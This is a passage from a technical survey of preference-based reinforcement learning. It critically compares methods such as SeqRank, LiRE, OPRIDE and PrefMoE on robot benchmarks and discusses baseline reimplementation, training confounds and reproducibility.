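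Across the eight tasks, Preference Transformer averaged 41%, the ordinary reward model 40% and IPL 24%, so the advantage Preference Transformer had on D4RL was almost gone. Short training may explain some of the gap between these methods and the true reward. When Choi and colleagues trained the ordinary model for 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300, its average rose to 57%.

Using Meta-World does not by itself solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tested 15 of its tasks, with data from a scripted expert and noisy copies of that expert. ATAC and PSPI generally did at least as well with wrong rewards as agents that copied the data. Choi and colleagues ran their control only with IQL, so a more pessimistic algorithm might perform better with wrong rewards on their data too. The control also tests only extreme errors, so a reward that is mostly right but fails outside the recorded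 behaviour, like the spoon reward, could still score well.

### Offline studies in 2026

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested their method mainly on Meta-World and AntMaze, and also on the D4RL robots and a kitchen task. The method tries to learn from only ten comparisons, chosen by how much they would reveal about the best policy. They ran the three wrong rewards on seven Meta-World tasks, and OPRIDE beat all three on every task. The scores below are normalised returns. IDRL is an earlier method that also chooses comparisons for the information they provide.

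| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | Preference Transformer | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
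| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On push, OPRIDE beats zero reward by only 1.6 points, although it beats Preference Transformer by 42. With ten comparisons, Preference Transformer did worse than zero reward on six of the seven tasks. Coffee-push and sweep are better evidence for OPRIDE because no wrong reward came close to it on those tasks. The control omits the true reward, so it does not show how much room for improvement remained.

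OPRIDE's results on the D4RL robots have no such control. On Walker2d's medium-expert set, Yang and colleagues report scores between 108.3 and 110.3 for all four methods compared. Preference Transformer scored 109.4, presumably also with ten comparisons, while in Kim and colleagues' experiments it scored 110.1 with 100. The small drop with 90% fewer labels suggests that the labels contribute little on this set.

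*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models to handle disagreement among annotators. The paper tests this method on six D4RL robot datasets, two AntMaze tasks and five Meta-World tasks, and compares it with three other ways of learning a reward, but not with a wrong reward. It also reverses up to 30% of the labels on the D4RL robot datasets to measure robustness to errors. A wrong-reward control is especially important in that test, because a score that barely falls could mean either that the reward model was robust to the errors or that the reward had little effect on the score.

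## Ranked lists built from pairwise answers in SeqRank and LiRE

Choi and colleagues collected Meta-World data on which an agent succeeds only if its reward is reasonably good, so the data are a fair test of their own method, Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE). LiRE and a slightly older method, SeqRank, try to get more training pairs out of each answer. Both assume that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The learner can then label the pair A and C without asking about it. Methods that draw two new segments for every question can rarely do this, because their answers seldom share a segment.

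### SeqRank's two schemes

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compare each new segment with an earlier one. The judge compares it with the previous segment in *sequential* comparison, and with the best segment so far in *root* comparison. Either way, $N$ answers use $N+1$ segments, while $N$ independent pairs would use $2N$.

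In one example, ten segments arrive in order with returns of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Sequential and root comparison each ask nine questions. Sequential comparison compares each segment with the one before it, so extra labels can be inferred only within an unbroken run of rises or falls. The run 8, 6, 4, 3 gives six ranked pairs from three answers, but 5, 1, 8 gives only two pairs from two answers, because the answers don't show how 5 ranks against 8. Sequential comparison gives 15 pairs in total. Root comparison compares each new segment with the best so far, and a segment that beats the current best also ranks above everything that segment had beaten. This gives 26 pairs, but the order of 6, 4, 3 and 7 remains unknown because each was compared only with 8.

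This order of arrival happens to be a good one. Over random orders, root comparison of $M$ segments gives an average of

$$2\Big(M-\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac1n\Big)$$

pairs, or about 14 for ten segments. As $M$ grows, the number of pairs per answer approaches 2 for root comparison and $1/(e-2)\approx1.39$ for sequential comparison.

Hwang and colleagues tested both schemes online by adding each to MRN, one of the methods built on PEBBLE. Plain MRN and the two modified versions received the same number of error-free answers, between 200 and 40,000 depending on the task, and ran with ten seeds.

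| Tasks | Independent pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five walking and running tasks, average return | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Six robot-arm tasks, average success rate | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 29.0% and 25.0% are relative improvements of root comparison over independent pairs. The 25.0% gain corresponds to 16 percentage points. Quadruped alone accounts for almost two thirds of the 29.0% gain, which drops to 13% without that task. Scores varied widely between seeds, but root comparison had the higher average on all eleven tasks, which would be very unlikely by chance. Sequential comparison made almost no difference on the arm tasks.

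The tests with people used a simulated cheetah robot that had to run as fast as possible. Five participants trained it from scratch with 200 answers. Its average return was 47.7% higher with root comparison than with independent pairs, and 38.6% higher with sequential comparison. Thirty others gave 20 answers each to adjust models already trained on synthetic labels. On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 2.20 for independent pairs, 3.00 for sequential comparison and 3.93 for root comparison. They found it convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. According to the SeqRank project page (2023), they judged mainly by how far the robot had moved. Distance is easy to judge consistently, so this was a weak test of the assumption that preferences are transitive.

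Hwang and colleagues also had a real UR-5 robot arm push a block to a target. They trained its policy in simulation, then continued on the real arm for 3,000 steps with a fresh reward model and 800 answers. The success rate was 34.4% with independent pairs, 41.0% with sequential comparison and 50.5% with root comparison.

### Sorting by binary insertion

SeqRank leaves many pairs in an unknown order, while LiRE builds a complete ranking by binary insertion, which Harms's 2017 program had also used to place clips. The judge compares each new segment with segments already in the list, one at a time, and each answer roughly halves the part of the list where the new segment can belong. If the judge calls a tie, the new segment joins the group of the segment it tied with and the search stops. LiRE then forms every possible pair from the list, including ties, and trains on them with the usual pairwise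 loss, an approach called rank-breaking.

Suppose seven of the ten segments above are already in order, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the segment with return 7 arrives. The judge compares it with 4, then 6, then 8, so three answers place it relative to all seven. In general, inserting a segment into a list of $g$ groups takes at most $\lceil\log_2(g+1)\rceil$ answers. For the second to the tenth segment, these limits are

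$$1+2+2+3+3+3+3+4+4=25.$$

Ten segments therefore need at most 25 answers and yield all $10\cdot9/2=45$ pairs.

With a list this short, LiRE does not produce more pairs than SeqRank. Twenty-five answers under root comparison cover 26 segments and give about 44 pairs on average. LiRE's advantage appears as the list grows. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, 100 answers placed about 47 segments in a list and produced about 1,130 pairs, whereas root comparison would average about 190. Some of that efficiency comes from ties, which end searches early. The 47 segments fell into about nine groups. Without ties, sorting 26 segments can take 99 answers.

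For the same number of answers, a complete ranking covers fewer segments than independent pairs do, so the reward model learns from less varied behaviour. In LiRE, 500 answers cover about 237 segments, compared with 1,000 in independent pairs. The questions must also be asked one at a time, because each depends on the previous answer, while several annotators can label independent pairs simultaneously.

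Each new segment takes more answers to place as a list gets longer, so LiRE builds several short lists instead of one long one. Starting a new list after every 100 answers lets the judge see more segments. Separate lists could presumably also go to separate annotators. However, when Choi and colleagues tested list length on two tasks with 500 answers, a single list worked best, so longer rankings helped more there than a wider choice of segments. The success rate on button-press-topdown was 77.7% with one list and 67.2% with five, and on lever-pull it was 99.3% with one and 95.7% with five.

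### The linear score function

LiRE also changes the formula that connects returns to preferences. Bradley-Terry compares the exponentials of the two returns. LiRE compares the returns themselves:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\hat R(\sigma^1)+\hat R(\sigma^2)}.$$

This requires positive returns, so the network outputs a reward between 0 and 2 for each step. The probability now depends on the ratio of the returns instead of their difference. Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change the probability, but adding a constant does, which is the reverse of Bradley-Terry.

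Suppose four segments are ranked, and each has a 73% chance of beating the one below it. Under Bradley-Terry, their returns could be 0, 1, 2 and 3, with equal gaps. Under the linear formula, returns of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 give the same probabilities, and the gap between the best two is more than seven times the gap between the worst two. Choi and colleagues suggest that this wider gap at the top helps the policy tell the best behaviour from the merely good. The judge's answers are the same in both cases, so the wider gaps come from the formula.

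### Results on Meta-World

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six seeds. "Ordinary" is a reward model that learns from independent pairs with Bradley-Terry. SeqRank also uses Bradley-Terry here, with its weaker sequential scheme.

| Task | Ordinary, 500 answers | SeqRank, 500 | LiRE, 500 | Ordinary, 1,000 | SeqRank, 1,000 | LiRE, 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Button-press-topdown | 9.6 | 17.6 | 67.2 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 83.1 |
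| Box-close | 10.3 | 13.2 | 51.5 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 89.1 |
| Dial-turn | 50.2 | 65.6 | 79.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.9 |
| Sweep | 79.8 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 0.1 | 1.7 | 79.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 81.5 |
| Sweep-into | 24.8 | 25.7 | 49.1 | 26.1 | 29.3 | 57.7 |
| Drawer-open | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Lever-pull | 50.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 50.9 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
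| Average | 40.4 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 43.8 | 54.0 | 82.9 |

With 1,000 answers, LiRE comes close to the 86.1% that agents average with the true reward. In this first collection of tasks, it clearly loses only on sweep. OPRL, in which Shin and colleagues choose pairs by ensemble disagreement, did best there with 500 answers, reaching 94.1%, and the ordinary model did best with 1,000. In a second collection, made from expert, noisy and random behaviour, LiRE lost on one of three tasks, box-close. It reached 25.3% on that task with 500 answers, against 41.0% for DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model.

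Choi and colleagues also report that LiRE averages 66.1% with 200 answers, while the ordinary model averages 43.8% with 1,000. They present this as evidence for ranked lists, but only LiRE used the linear formula in that comparison.

### Separating the list from the formula

Another experiment used 500 answers and varied the two changes independently. The table shows success rates on button-press-topdown and averages over all eight tasks, after 300 or 5,000 passes through the labels.

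| Test | Formula | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Button-press-topdown, 300 passes | Bradley-Terry | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Button-press-topdown, 300 passes | Linear | 36.9 | 67.2 |
| All eight tasks, 300 passes | Bradley-Terry | 40.4 | 45.9 |
| All eight tasks, 300 passes | Linear | 53.7 | 74.8 |
| All eight tasks, 5,000 passes | Bradley-Terry | 56.7 | 74.6 |
| All eight tasks, 5,000 passes | Linear | – | 81.0 |

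At the standard 300 passes, ranked lists alone add only three points on button-press-topdown and five on average. The linear formula alone adds more, and using both adds far more than the sum of their separate gains. On sweep-into, the entire gain comes from the formula.

After longer training of 5,000 passes, however, the lists add 18 points without the linear formula, which then adds only six more. Much of the formula's earlier benefit may therefore have come from faster learning. The six points are also uncertain, because most of them come from button-press-topdown-wall, whose reported score may be a copying error. The paper gives the same mean and standard deviation (77.27 and 13.52) for that task as for button-press-topdown. Without button-press-topdown-wall, the linear formula adds less than two points.

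In another test, the formula improved the ordinary model on all four tasks but brought no overall gain to Preference Transformer or DPPO.

A complete ranking also allows a *listwise* loss, which fits several segments at once. Choi and colleagues assigned evenly spaced target scores to the groups in a list, drew ten segments at a time, and trained the model to match each segment's chance of ranking first under those scores. The pairwise loss did better on most tasks, and it averaged 74.8% against 67.0% with 500 answers and 82.9% against 70.1% with 1,000. But with 500 answers, the whole difference came from one task, button-press-topdown-wall. The listwise loss also reached 99% on sweep, the task on which LiRE otherwise loses. These results do not contradict Zhu and colleagues' proof that fitting full rankings is more efficient, because that proof concerns the Plackett-Luce probability of the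 observed order, while the listwise loss tested here fits assigned scores.

### Wrong answers and human answers

One wrong answer in a linked series of questions can make more than one label wrong. When a segment with return 7 is inserted into a list of segments with returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, a wrong answer against 8 puts it at the top and creates one wrong pair. A wrong answer against 4 sends the search into the lower half, so the segment ends up just below 4 and is wrongly ranked under 4, 5 and 6. Mistakes create more wrong pairs when the two compared segments are farther apart, so a mistake on a close call creates few.

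Choi and colleagues had the scripted teacher reverse up to 30% of its answers at random, including answers on obvious pairs. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of independent pairs with the same linear formula. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% errors still outperformed independent pairs without errors. One likely reason is that each segment appears in dozens of pairs, most of which remain correct when the segment moves a few places in the list. LiRE was more sensitive to a teacher who sees fewer differences than to these random errors. The teacher normally called a tie when two returns differed by less than 12.5 on a scale from 0 to 250. Doubling this threshold eliminated LiRE's advantage on button-press-topdown.

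For a test with human judgement, one of the authors gave 200 answers for each of three methods on new button-press-topdown data:

| Formula | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| Linear | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

Here the ranked lists brought a large gain even with Bradley-Terry. But all the answers came from a single judge who had helped design the method, so the result is weak evidence of how it would work with other people. The judge could probably also tell the methods apart, since LiRE keeps showing the same segment until it finds that segment's place in the list.

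### When preferences are not transitive

A teacher that compares returns without errors or ties always gives transitive answers, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. SeqRank's simulated tests are therefore as favourable as possible to its assumption of transitivity. LiRE's teacher does declare ties, which break this assumption. For example, if three segments have returns of 100, 110 and 120, the teacher declares the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefers the third to the first. If LiRE compares the first and third segments with the second, it puts all three in one group, and the reward model trains on a tie between the first and third even though the teacher would prefer the third. LiRE's good results show that it can tolerate errors of this size.

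People can also have intransitive preferences without making a mistake. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two gaits is better on at least two of speed, smoothness and posture. Gait A ranks first, second and third on these criteria, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. As Choi and colleagues point out, no reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the problem affects every method that learns a single reward. Ranked lists make it worse because they can hide the conflict. Independent questions about the three pairs would at least record all three answers, whereas LiRE may never query the judge about A and C. It then adds the label that A is preferred to C, which the judge would have reversed, and the data contain no sign of the conflict.

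Choi and colleagues suggest building a separate list for each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) instead drops the single reward and defines a task by the probability that each outcome is preferred to each other outcome. It requires only that the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1, so preferences can be circular.

### Work that builds on LiRE

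Later researchers have used LiRE's dataset more than its ranked lists. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train on the same eight Meta-World tasks. Their method, APPO, changes how the policy learns but keeps the ordinary reward model. It averages 53.9% with 500 answers and 56.1% with 1,000. These results are well below LiRE's published scores, which their table omits. They mention LiRE as one of the techniques that could supply APPO's reward, but don't report testing the two together.

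*CLARIFY* (2025) also uses LiRE's data, with a teacher that skips any pair whose returns are close. At the lower of two skipping rates, LiRE beat the ordinary model on eight of nine tasks but trailed OPRL on six. CLARIFY's method, which learns to choose pairs that are easy to tell apart, beat LiRE on all nine at that rate. Skipped pairs are difficult to handle in binary insertion, because each answer determines which half of the list to search next.

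Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, tested LiRE on data from agents that had explored without any task. With 2,000 comparisons, LiRE scored below OPRL in three of four groups of tasks, and far below their own method in all four. Their method learns a general description of how the environment behaves before it uses the preferences. On human-labelled button-press data from the LiRE study, the two methods scored about the same, with 70.0% for LiRE and 71.2% for the new method. On two human-labelled datasets in which a robot hand turns a pen, LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4, while the new method scored 70.2 and 89.0. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to LiRE's need for segments that recur across comparisons. The pen labels already existed, so LiRE could not choose which segments to compare, and without shared segments transitivity adds no new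 pairs.

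## Comparing with a method that has no public code

LiRE's lead over SeqRank depends partly on how well Choi and colleagues ran SeqRank, which another group invented. Researchers comparing their method with a rival usually run the rival's official code on the same tasks, with the same labels and number of seeds. If they cannot find that code, they can leave the rival out, write their own version, copy its published scores or ask its developers for help, but each choice limits what a good result proves.

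### What each choice does to a claim

Li, Kethireddy and Das left TREND out of their tests with wrong labels because it had no public code. Such an omission does little harm if a paper states it and limits its claims to the methods tested. Without TREND, the experiments compare only one filter for wrong labels, RIME's, with methods that have none, so they show little about filters in general. An unexplained omission is worse, because readers cannot tell whether the omitted method would have done better. Methods with public code are sometimes omitted too, as when Kang and Oh left LiRE's scores out of their table.

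Researchers can reuse another method's published scores only if their experiments use the same tasks, data and feedback budget. Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank on agents that kept collecting new behaviour, so Choi and colleagues had no published offline scores to copy. Even when the conditions match, a published score can be misleading. When Li, Kethireddy and Das repeated one of RIME's experiments, they got half the published score. If a new method scored between the two figures, whether it beat RIME would depend on which figure was used.

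The original authors may share their code if asked, or at least confirm details missing from the paper. Readers can check the outcome only if somebody then publishes the code or the settings.

Reimplementing the other method allows a direct comparison, but a low score could mean either that the method is worse or that the reimplementation is faulty. Rahtz needed eight months to get a simplified version of the 2017 system working, and few researchers will spend that long on a competitor's method. Mistakes and poor tuning usually lower a score, so the comparison is more convincing when the reimplemented method scores higher than the new one than when it scores lower.

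### Rivals adapted to a new setting

Researchers also rebuild or alter comparison methods whose original version does not fit the new experiment. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot on a new task using only preferences collected on other tasks. One comparison method, PEARL, matches trajectories from the old and new tasks and transfers the preference labels to the new task. PEARL was designed for fixed data and for tasks with the same number of inputs, so Wang and colleagues built an "enhanced variant" that trains online in the same way as PrefO2O and fills missing inputs with zeros.

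When the old and new tasks used different robots, this variant's labels lost most of their accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to PEARL's matching of raw states and actions. But the published PEARL does not handle transfer between robots with different inputs, so this failure reflects only on the padded version. The tests on a single type of robot are a fairer test of PEARL itself, although the shared online training may have made the variant stronger or weaker than the original.

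Wang and colleagues also changed the amount of data for PrefFew, which learns from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one. PrefFew's inventors assumed about 10,000 labels from ten tasks. Wang and colleagues gave it 100 labels from each of three tasks, plus 100 on the new task, and it did poorly throughout. They attribute this to the shortage of labels. The result supports PrefO2O when labels are scarce, but does not show which method would do better with 10,000.

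A similar problem affects LiRE in the OPRIDE study. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on ten tasks, presumably with the ten answers per task that they used in their main experiments, and OPRIDE scored higher on nine. Without ties, ten answers are enough to rank only five or six segments, which gives 10 to 15 pairs, or 1 to 1.5 per answer. LiRE normally gets about 11 pairs per answer, so with so few answers it had almost none of its usual advantage.

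Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME to fixed data for their tests of PrefMoE. They describe this version in detail, including the network sizes, the learning rate and the loss above which the filter reverses a label. But the original RIME pretrains its reward model while the agent explores, and an agent trained on fixed data does not explore. The adapted version therefore lacks a component that made the filter much more effective in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

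The methods in this comparison also use different kinds of reward network, as the table shows. The scores are averages over six D4RL robot datasets.

| Method | Reward network | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary reward model | Scores each step separately | 60.7 |
| RIME-offline | Scores each step separately, with a label filter | 67.3 |
| PrefMMT | Transformer that takes earlier steps into account | 77.4 |
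| PrefMoE | The same transformer with four specialised parts | 84.3 |

PrefMoE beats RIME-offline by 17 points, but most of that lead comes from the transformer. Adding the filter and an ensemble of three networks to a step-by-step model raises its score by 6.6 points, and adding specialised parts to the transformer raises its score by 6.9. The comparison does not include a transformer with the filter, so it cannot show whether RIME's idea or PrefMoE's works better. When Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 30% of the labels, RIME-offline overtook PrefMMT, by 59.8 to 57.0, despite its simpler network.

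### Whose code LiRE's authors used

Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with five published methods and an ordinary reward model. Their appendix gives the following information about the published methods:

| Rival | Source of the code | Settings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | Official code for the reward model, a public library for the policy | Yes |
| DPPO | Official code | Yes |
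| IPL | Official code | Yes |
| OPRL | None named | Yes |
| SeqRank | None named | No |

A blank entry does not prove that a method had no code. OPRL has an official implementation, which Yang and colleagues used in the OPRIDE study. Hwang and colleagues state in their SeqRank abstract that the source code is in the paper's supplementary material, although the abstract on their project page omits this sentence. Choi and colleagues may have used the supplement, obtained the SeqRank code privately or written their own version.

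The choice of variant matters more than the origin of the code. Choi and colleagues ran SeqRank's sequential scheme, although the root scheme had done better in SeqRank's own tests. LiRE would get several times as many pairs per answer as the root scheme, so it might still win, but the published comparison does not include the root scheme.

The tested version also seems to treat ties differently from the original. SeqRank assumes transitivity only for strict preferences, and Choi and colleagues extended this assumption to ties. Without ties, the sequential scheme should produce about 1.39 pairs per answer, but they measured 2.20. Ties probably raised the number because a tie does not interrupt a run of rising or falling segments, so the runs become longer and yield more inferred labels.

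### How the score formula changes the gap

In the main comparison, LiRE uses its linear formula for preference probabilities, while SeqRank uses the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Choi and colleagues also ran SeqRank with the linear formula, which they describe as the fairer comparison. The table shows the average percentage success rates over the eight Meta-World tasks.

| Formula | SeqRank, 500 answers | LiRE, 500 answers | SeqRank, 1,000 answers | LiRE, 1,000 answers |
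|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry | 50.3 | 45.9 | 54.0 | – |
| Linear | 61.8 | 74.8 | 67.5 | 82.9 |

With 500 answers, LiRE leads SeqRank by 24.5 points in the main comparison and by 13.0 when both methods use the linear formula. When both use Bradley-Terry, SeqRank leads by 4.4 points. This lead comes entirely from lever-pull, where SeqRank succeeds 95.7% of the time and LiRE 57.9%. The two methods are level on average across the other seven tasks. The evidence that LiRE's lists are better than SeqRank's after standard training therefore depends on the linear formula.

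The remaining 13-point average lead also varies across tasks. On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE scores 79.1% and SeqRank 24.1%, which accounts for more than half of that lead. LiRE's average lead on the other tasks is 7.0 points. On sweep, SeqRank scores higher, 86.3% to 77.5%.

Random variation between runs probably does not explain the whole lead. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over six runs, the 13-point lead has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Without button-press-topdown-wall, the lead is 7.0 points with a standard error of about 3.6, so the true lead could be much smaller or close to 14.

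Results on three walking and hopping tasks from another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, also support LiRE. In these tests, every preference method used the linear formula and 500 answers. The scores are average episode returns.

| Task | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 54.0 | 80.8 | 99.1 | 158.0 |
| Walker | 677.4 | 698.8 | 822.3 | 839.6 |
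| Humanoid | 84.4 | 80.7 | 104.1 | 250.9 |

LiRE leads on all three tasks, and on Walker it nearly matches the agent trained on the true reward.

Another result suggests that the SeqRank runs were sound. SeqRank's ranked lists contained only 2.3 groups of segments on average, so it should perform about as well as LiRE with very short lists. Choi and colleagues tested this by starting a new LiRE list after every two answers. LiRE then scored 59.5% on button-press-topdown and 69.8% on lever-pull, compared with 54.9% and 74.3% for SeqRank with the same formula. A serious bug in the SeqRank code would probably have produced a larger difference.

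### Equal passes, unequal training

Choi and colleagues trained the ordinary reward model and LiRE's for 300 passes through the labels, and presumably SeqRank's too. But a method that derives more pairs from each answer gets more training out of every pass. Their batch size is 512 pairs, and the network's weights change once per batch. If each pass covers every pair once, the training with 500 answers works out as follows:

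| Method | Pairs | Batches per pass | Updates in 300 passes | Success, Bradley-Terry | Success, linear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary model | 500 | 1 | 300 | 40.4% | 53.7% |
| SeqRank | about 1,100 | 3 | 900 | 50.3% | 61.8% |
| LiRE | about 5,700 | 12 | 3,600 | 45.9% | 74.8% |

With the linear formula, success rises with the number of updates. LiRE's reward model is updated twelve times as often as the ordinary one and four times as often as SeqRank's. The extra pairs may contain useful information, but methods with more pairs also train for longer, so these results cannot separate the two effects.

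Longer training greatly improved the ordinary model, which is the simplest baseline. When Choi and colleagues trained it for 5,000 passes instead of 300, its success rate rose from 9.6% to 32.9% on button-press-topdown and from 0.1% to 25.4% on button-press-topdown-wall. Its average over eight tasks reached 56.7%, compared with 50.3% for SeqRank after 300 passes, so training the baseline for longer helped more than switching to SeqRank.

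By this count, the ordinary model gets 5,000 updates in 5,000 passes. LiRE with the same Bradley-Terry formula gets about 3,600 in its standard training and scores 45.9%, so the ordinary model is ahead when the two get broadly similar numbers of updates. LiRE leads when both train for 5,000 passes, but it then gets about 60,000 updates. Choi and colleagues report no 5,000-pass run for SeqRank or for the ordinary model with the linear formula, so the effect of longer training on LiRE's lead over either is unknown.

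A fairer test would give every method the same number of updates. Alternatively, it could hold back some labelled pairs and keep the version of each reward model that best predicts their labels, as Yuan and colleagues did for PrefMoE and the methods they compared it with.

### Scores that differ within one paper

The LiRE paper reports different scores in two tables for SeqRank, one of the methods it compares LiRE with. With the Bradley-Terry formula, SeqRank succeeds on box-close 13.2% of the time in the main results and 26.8% in a later table that compares formulas. Its scores on the other three tasks in the later table differ from the main results by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The scores for the ordinary model, Preference Transformer and DPPO are the same in both tables, so Choi and colleagues probably used different SeqRank runs for each.

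The largest discrepancy is in OPRL's score on lever-pull, which is 54.7% in one table and 96.0% in the other. The reported spreads are 12.8 and 4.0 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 41-point difference. One of the figures may be an error, or the settings may have changed.

LiRE ranks first despite these differences. Using the later figures would raise SeqRank's average from 50.3% to 52.1% and OPRL's from 42.5% to 47.7%. The differences matter more to anyone who copies a score for a single task, because the choice of table could double SeqRank's result on box-close.

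### Evidence on seeds and code details

Studies of ordinary reinforcement learning found similar problems before LiRE appeared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed enough to look as if they came from different algorithms. Different public implementations of the same algorithm also produced clearly different results.

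Somebody who rebuilds a method from its central equations may leave out much of what made it work. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with the older TRPO and found that most of PPO's higher reward came from additions to its code, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate, rather than from its new training objective.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran several algorithms 100 times per game on a set of Atari games and found that comparisons based on a few runs could lead to different conclusions. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which B-Pref uses. Combining tasks also helps. For LiRE and SeqRank, six runs on one task give little evidence about a difference of five points, but 48 runs across eight tasks can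 reveal an average difference of 13.

### What the conference rules require

SeqRank appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference that asks authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) includes a copy of the checklist and its guidelines. Under these guidelines, reviewers may not reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as a full description of the algorithm or access to a trained model.

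Under the guidelines, authors should provide scripts for the baselines as well as for the new method. If some experiments are not reproducible, they should state which ones and why. For error bars, they should explain what varies between runs and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

The checklist relies heavily on the authors' own answers. Ben Yahmed and colleagues answer "N/A" to the question about code, which, under the guidelines, is only for papers without experiments that require code. But they test their algorithm against eight other algorithms in simulations, with 20 trials for each setting. They describe many of the other algorithms' settings, several taken from the original papers, so a reader could try to repeat the tests.

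Authors who release code may not put it where later researchers will look. Yang and colleagues put OPRIDE's code in the supplementary material and promised to make it public after acceptance. SeqRank's code is also in supplementary material. A supplement is enough for a reviewer, but someone who searches only public repositories could conclude that no code exists.

### How to make a rebuild checkable

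A rebuilt baseline is easier to trust if it first reproduces a published result for the original method. For SeqRank, a quick test is the ten-segment example on the project page by Hwang and colleagues, which should give 15 pairs with the sequential scheme and 26 with the root scheme. A program that gives other totals has a mistake in how it infers labels. Over many random orders without ties, the sequential scheme should also come close to 1.39 pairs per answer.

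A rebuild can produce the correct pair counts even if the agent does not learn properly. To test the learning, the rebuild should repeat one of the original experiments, such as adding SeqRank to MRN on the walking and running tasks, where both schemes raised the average return. If the rebuild reproduces those gains but does badly offline, the offline setting is the likely cause. If it reproduces neither gain, the code or its settings may be wrong.

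The comparison with LiRE also shows which details a report on a rebuilt rival should include:

- **The variant and any changes to it.** For SeqRank, these are the choice between sequential and root comparison, the treatment of ties and the formula for preference probabilities.
- **The amount of training and tuning.** The number of weight updates is more informative than the number of passes. Authors should also state how many settings they tried for the rival and for their own method.
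- **The result of every run.** SeqRank averaged 46.7% on box-close with the linear formula, with a spread of 36.5 points. Individual scores would show whether most runs were mediocre or some succeeded while others failed completely.
- **The code for the rebuilt rival.** The inventors of the original method can then correct mistakes, and later researchers do not have to start again from the paper.

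## From trajectory ratings to ranks in R4

SeqRank and LiRE get extra training pairs by linking comparisons together. A judge can also order many pairs by grading one trajectory at a time on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. Each trajectory then ranks above all those with lower grades. If 100 trajectories are spread evenly over ten grades, the grades order 4,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs, whereas 100 comparisons of separate pairs order only 100.

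Grades also carry information that comparisons lack. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a judge comparing two poor clips can say which is better or call a tie, but cannot say that both are bad. However, grades do not rank clips that receive the same grade, and the judge has to apply the same standard to every clip.

### A loss with one best value per grade

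White and colleagues fit the reward model by predicting which grade the judge will give each clip. They compute the predicted return of every graded clip and rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1. They then divide this range into one interval per grade, placing the boundaries so that each interval contains as many clips as the judge put in that grade. If the judge called six of ten clips bad, the first boundary lies halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest returns. For a clip with rescaled return $\tilde R$, the predicted probability of grade $i$ is

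$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})}},$$

where $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the boundaries of grade $i$, $n$ is the number of grades and $k$ reflects how consistent the judge is. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the judge actually gave.

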